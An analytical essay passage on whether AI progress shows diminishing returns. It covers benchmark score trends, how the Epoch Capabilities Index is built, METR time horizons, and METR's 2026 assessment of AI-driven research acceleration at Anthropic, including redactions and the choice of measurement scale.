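According to the logs, both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could monitor their spending and the instructions encouraged them to use it all. So they didn't fail for lack of time or tokens, and a larger budget would not have helped unless something made them use it. Leaving the budget unused is a different problem from accumulating errors in a long calculation. A task's length in hours doesn't measure how often someone doing it must recognise that an approach isn't working and start again.

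The evidence covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress. To counter this, it recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

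A reader of the study commented that some of the failures, such as stopping early and misjudging the budget, may come from OpenClaw, the scaffold the agents ran in, rather than from the models. If so, better software could fix them without any improvement in the models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with more papers, newer models and improved scaffolds.

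## Whether successive models show diminishing returns

OpenAI's record of real requests covers one company and less than a year. Benchmarks go back further and cover many developers' models, so they are the basis for most arguments about whether each new model adds less than the last.

### A year of scores on hard tests

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, compare the leading models' scores in October 2025 with those from around the start of that year. The last column converts the scores into odds of success:

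| Test | Start of 2025 | October 2025 | Gain (points) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% | 20 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | 10% | 25% | 15 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75% | 85% | 10 | 1.9 |

Models improved most on the test with the lowest starting score, whether improvement is measured in points or in odds. Someone who followed only GPQA Diamond, where models already scored 75%, would have seen much less progress.

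Scores on such tests start low partly because designers often remove questions that current models can answer. The next models' scores can then do almost nothing but rise, so a quick rise on a new test tends to exaggerate general progress.

Scores from different dates can also come from different test conditions. The AI Security Institute's 2026 figure of 42% for Humanity's Last Exam came from runs with unusually large token budgets, half of them with feedback on each answer. The rise from 25% to 42% therefore reflects both better models and more generous test conditions.

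### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark stops being useful once scores approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve again. This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question.

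Here are the scores the formula gives on two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 140:

| Capability C | Score if α = 0.1 | Score if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 12% |
| 140 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 73% | 88% |
| 160 | 88% | 98% |

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best fit known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, so a model at 150 isn't 25% more capable than one at 120.

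Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to the ECI since 2023 and checks how well each one predicts later models. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for models without reasoning training and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises roughly two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI allowed most of the eight curves only to stay straight or bend upwards, so those curves could not have shown a slowdown. But the second of two separate lines can be shallower than the first, and a line with a break can bend either way, so the method could have detected a clear slowdown after reasoning models arrived.

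### Gains per year, per unit of compute and per dollar

A straight line against time doesn't mean constant returns to what developers put in. Suppose an index gains 10 points a year while training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated earlier, and the price of computing falls by 30% a year:

| Year | Index | Compute | Cost | Points per extra unit of compute | Points per extra unit of cost |
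|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 130 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 140 | 16 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 150 | 64 | 22 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The index gains 10 points every year, but each extra unit of compute adds three-quarters less than it did the year before, and each extra dollar adds almost two-thirds less. Keeping the yearly gain steady requires spending to nearly triple every year. If compute only doubled each year, the index would gain 5 points a year.

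The table also attributes all the gains to compute, although developers improve their methods at the same time. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls these improvements "compute multipliers", a term from Anthropic. A multiplier of 3 means a new method does as much with one unit of compute as the old method did with three. "Effective compute" is training compute times all the multipliers.

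If methods improved threefold a year in the example, effective compute would grow twelvefold. Under the same logarithmic relation, quadrupling compute with unchanged methods would add only 5.6 points. Returns to compute alone can therefore be considerably worse than they appear in a plot of successive models.

The gains of 2025 are a real example of this problem. Bengio and colleagues say that they came largely without larger training runs, and take this as a sign that developers still have clever techniques to discover. A plot of that year's scores against the size of training runs would rise almost vertically, but it wouldn't show how much a larger run improves scores. Developers were instead spending more on reinforcement learning and inference, and Ord's estimates suggest that returns to reinforcement learning diminish quickly.

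### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the evidence: benchmark results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Other estimates differ a good deal. Lorica gives the third and fourth rows below, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the first and last:

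| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, possibly 1.3 to 3 times |

The estimate of 1.4 is the most relevant to diminishing returns. Naam says much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that starts behind can use methods others have already worked out, so its scores can rise quickly while the industry's best scores rise at their usual pace. According to Infobae, METR also warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast.

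Outsiders can't test the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

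uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, gives METR's two reasons to expect a slower pace: returns diminish, and progress depends on scaling compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need remarkable growth in other inputs. METR then found no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and Infobae reports that METR is not confident in this conclusion.

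Even if that finding is correct, it wouldn't establish constant returns, because a company with enough money can keep improving its models for a year while each improvement costs more than the last.

Most of the evidence that could settle whether returns are diminishing is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing parts, including how much compute, data and algorithms each contribute to progress, which anyone calculating the returns to each input would need to know. Those figures might not settle the question either, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

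Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he argues that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR, and he calls the information commercially sensitive. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, even if both reasons are sincere. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL notes that AI companies give METR access and tokens.

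### AI assistance or larger inputs

Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI assistance. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, progress without AI would be less than 1.1 times as fast, at the same 80% share.

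METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. But a company can hire more people, buy more data and run more experiments without growing its training runs any faster. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano tentatively attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. They don't settle how much AI contributed.

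These two explanations overlap because running thousands of AI agents costs money. Suppose Anthropic doubles its research budget and spends the extra money on running agents. An economist could attribute the resulting progress to the larger budget, while METR could attribute it to AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare that progress with what the same money would have produced if spent on salaries and ordinary experiments.

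Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Faster software progress first has to make up for training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up. If compute and software each contributed half of the growth in effective compute before, software now has to improve three times as fast to double that growth. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

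The next step is that better methods require experiments as well as researchers. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then adds an allowance for the easy ideas researchers have already used up, and arrives at roughly ten times the labour.

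On these figures, ten times the labour produces twice the progress, so a company's progress can accelerate even while its returns to labour diminish steeply. But the calculation isn't evidence of diminishing returns, because the formula assumes them.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speedups don't make the whole company equally faster.

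Sustaining a faster pace of efficiency gains is harder than reaching it. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. A team that doubles its effort every year then gets one doubling a year. To get two doublings a year, it has to quadruple its effort every year. A single jump in productivity isn't enough to sustain the faster pace, because the extra progress uses up easy ideas faster.

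Cotra thinks AI could meet this demand, since better models would speed up researchers further. Each generation of models would have to add enough help to offset the growing difficulty of the work. One year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to show whether that will happen.

### The same progress on two scales

Saying that gains are shrinking means comparing their sizes. This requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Hotel stars, by contrast, only rank hotels, so nobody can say whether the step from four stars to five is larger than the step from two to three.

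No current measure of AI is an interval scale for capability in general, meaning a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. A given gap in Elo ratings implies the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, and winning is close to what people mean by being good at chess. But in programming, an agent can win nearly every comparison by a tiny margin, so a large Elo gap can reflect a small difference in capability.

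The ECI's intervals depend on the logistic curve. If successive models score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% on a benchmark, the logistic curve treats the four gains as equal. Psychologists sometimes use a curve based on the normal distribution instead, which makes each gain smaller than the one before, with the last about 30% smaller than the first. The two curves are so similar over most of their range that researchers often can't tell from test results which is right.

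Changing from the ECI to the time horizon makes a much larger difference. The next table applies Naam's rule of thumb, a doubling of the 80% horizon for every five ECI points, to the invented series from before, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes:

| Compute | Index | Points per extra unit of compute | 80% horizon | Minutes per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | – | 15 minutes | – |
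| 4 | 130 | 3.3 | 1 hour | 15 |
| 16 | 140 | 0.8 | 4 hours | 15 |
| 64 | 150 | 0.2 | 16 hours | 15 |

For the same four models with the same compute, returns to compute fall sharply when measured on the index but are constant when measured in minutes. If the index gained 15 points a year, the horizon would grow eightfold a year, and returns in minutes would increase. Ord's point that one record of progress can show either kind of return applies to the two best-known charts in the field.

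One argument for using minutes is that employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can finish twice as much work in one go may be worth twice as much. But working time exaggerates differences in ability, even between people. An expert can be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors on the same task, and few people would call the expert ten times as intelligent.

Treating minutes as units of capability also gives odd results when the horizon keeps doubling. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months later, at about 12. That gain of about 7 hours would count as more progress than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Using the logarithm of the horizon avoids this conclusion and turns the exponential into a nearly straight line like the ECI's. But getting more sensible results from the logarithm doesn't establish how large the steps in capability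 really are.

Conversions between the two scales can also be inaccurate for the most capable models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the ECI difference between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings. Starting from 12 hours, this gives Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. On METR's later and longer test suite, GPT-6 Astra, released about five months after Mythos Preview, had a horizon of only about one working week. The suites differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason to distrust horizons that haven't been measured.

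METR's finding about Anthropic also depends on the benchmark's scale. The company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the report as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up of 1.9 times assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much capability as a point gained in 2024. It would disappear if the later points represented half as much capability, and would be nearly fourfold if they represented twice as much.

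Whether Anthropic has met one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, is judged partly using an index whose units have no agreed meaning. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

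### Whether progress sped up in 2024

A separate dispute is about an earlier acceleration, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. *metr time horizons now 10x year* finds that horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as METR's original trend, and that progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024. Because METR's choice of tasks could have produced the change in horizons, the paper uses the ECI as a check.

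Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index it built from several maths benchmarks, and results on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later models' results, then added one more data point and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months of results.

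The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For each, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest again worked best. The result held when the researchers prepared the data in other ways, including one designed to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because of its unusual rules. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

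The other three measures agree, but this is weaker support than it looks because all three rely heavily on maths and programming. Suppose models' knowledge improves by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15. An index that is 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning rises by 7 points a year. If test designers then raise reasoning's share to 80%, the index rises by 13 points a year, so progress seems to have nearly doubled in speed even though the models are improving at the same rates as before.

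Something like this could have happened to the ECI if researchers responded to reasoning models by writing tests of reasoning. The ECI doesn't use fixed weights, but the newest models mostly have results on newer tests, and those results determine their scores.

METR's horizons could have a related problem, because the test suite combines a set of very short tasks with sets of much longer ones. Under the chain model, a small gain in accuracy per step raises success on long tasks much more than on short ones. Once models have mastered the short tasks, their scores start to depend on the long ones. Scores may then rise faster, and the models really can finish more long tasks, even if accuracy per step improves at the same rate as before.

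Smoothly stretching a scale can straighten a gentle curve but not a sharp bend, so a sudden change of pace is harder to attribute to the scale than a gradual one. The scale could produce a sharp bend only if it had a break at the level models had reached by that date, which joining two sets of tests could cause. However, Epoch AI finds that several smoothly accelerating curves fit the individual measures nearly as well as two lines do, so the data don't show whether the change was sudden.

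There is therefore strong evidence that progress in maths and programming scores has accelerated, but not that progress in AI capability in general has. Epoch AI also limits its conclusion to these fields, noting that programs can check answers in them and that developers have deliberately trained models for them. A better test would give old and new models the same tools and the same broad set of tasks, including enough tasks that programs can't check.

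### Claims that hold on any scale

Some claims about progress don't require equal score differences to represent equal gains in ability. If one model does better than another on every test in a set, stretching the scale doesn't change their order. A model can also complete a task that earlier models couldn't. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

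Researchers can measure diminishing returns on a specific task with a stated cost. Dollars and seconds are interval scales, so METR could establish that agents in the NanoGPT speedrun gained less from each additional dollar. If METR gave each new model the same starting record and budget, it could see whether successive models were adding larger or smaller improvements, without having to define capability.

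The answer would apply only to that contest. Someone who picks jobs after seeing the results can also make progress look fast or slow, because there will always be some jobs that new models have just managed and others that they still can't do. Researchers would have to choose the jobs and budgets before the models came out, include work outside maths and programming, and keep reporting the jobs that no model completes.
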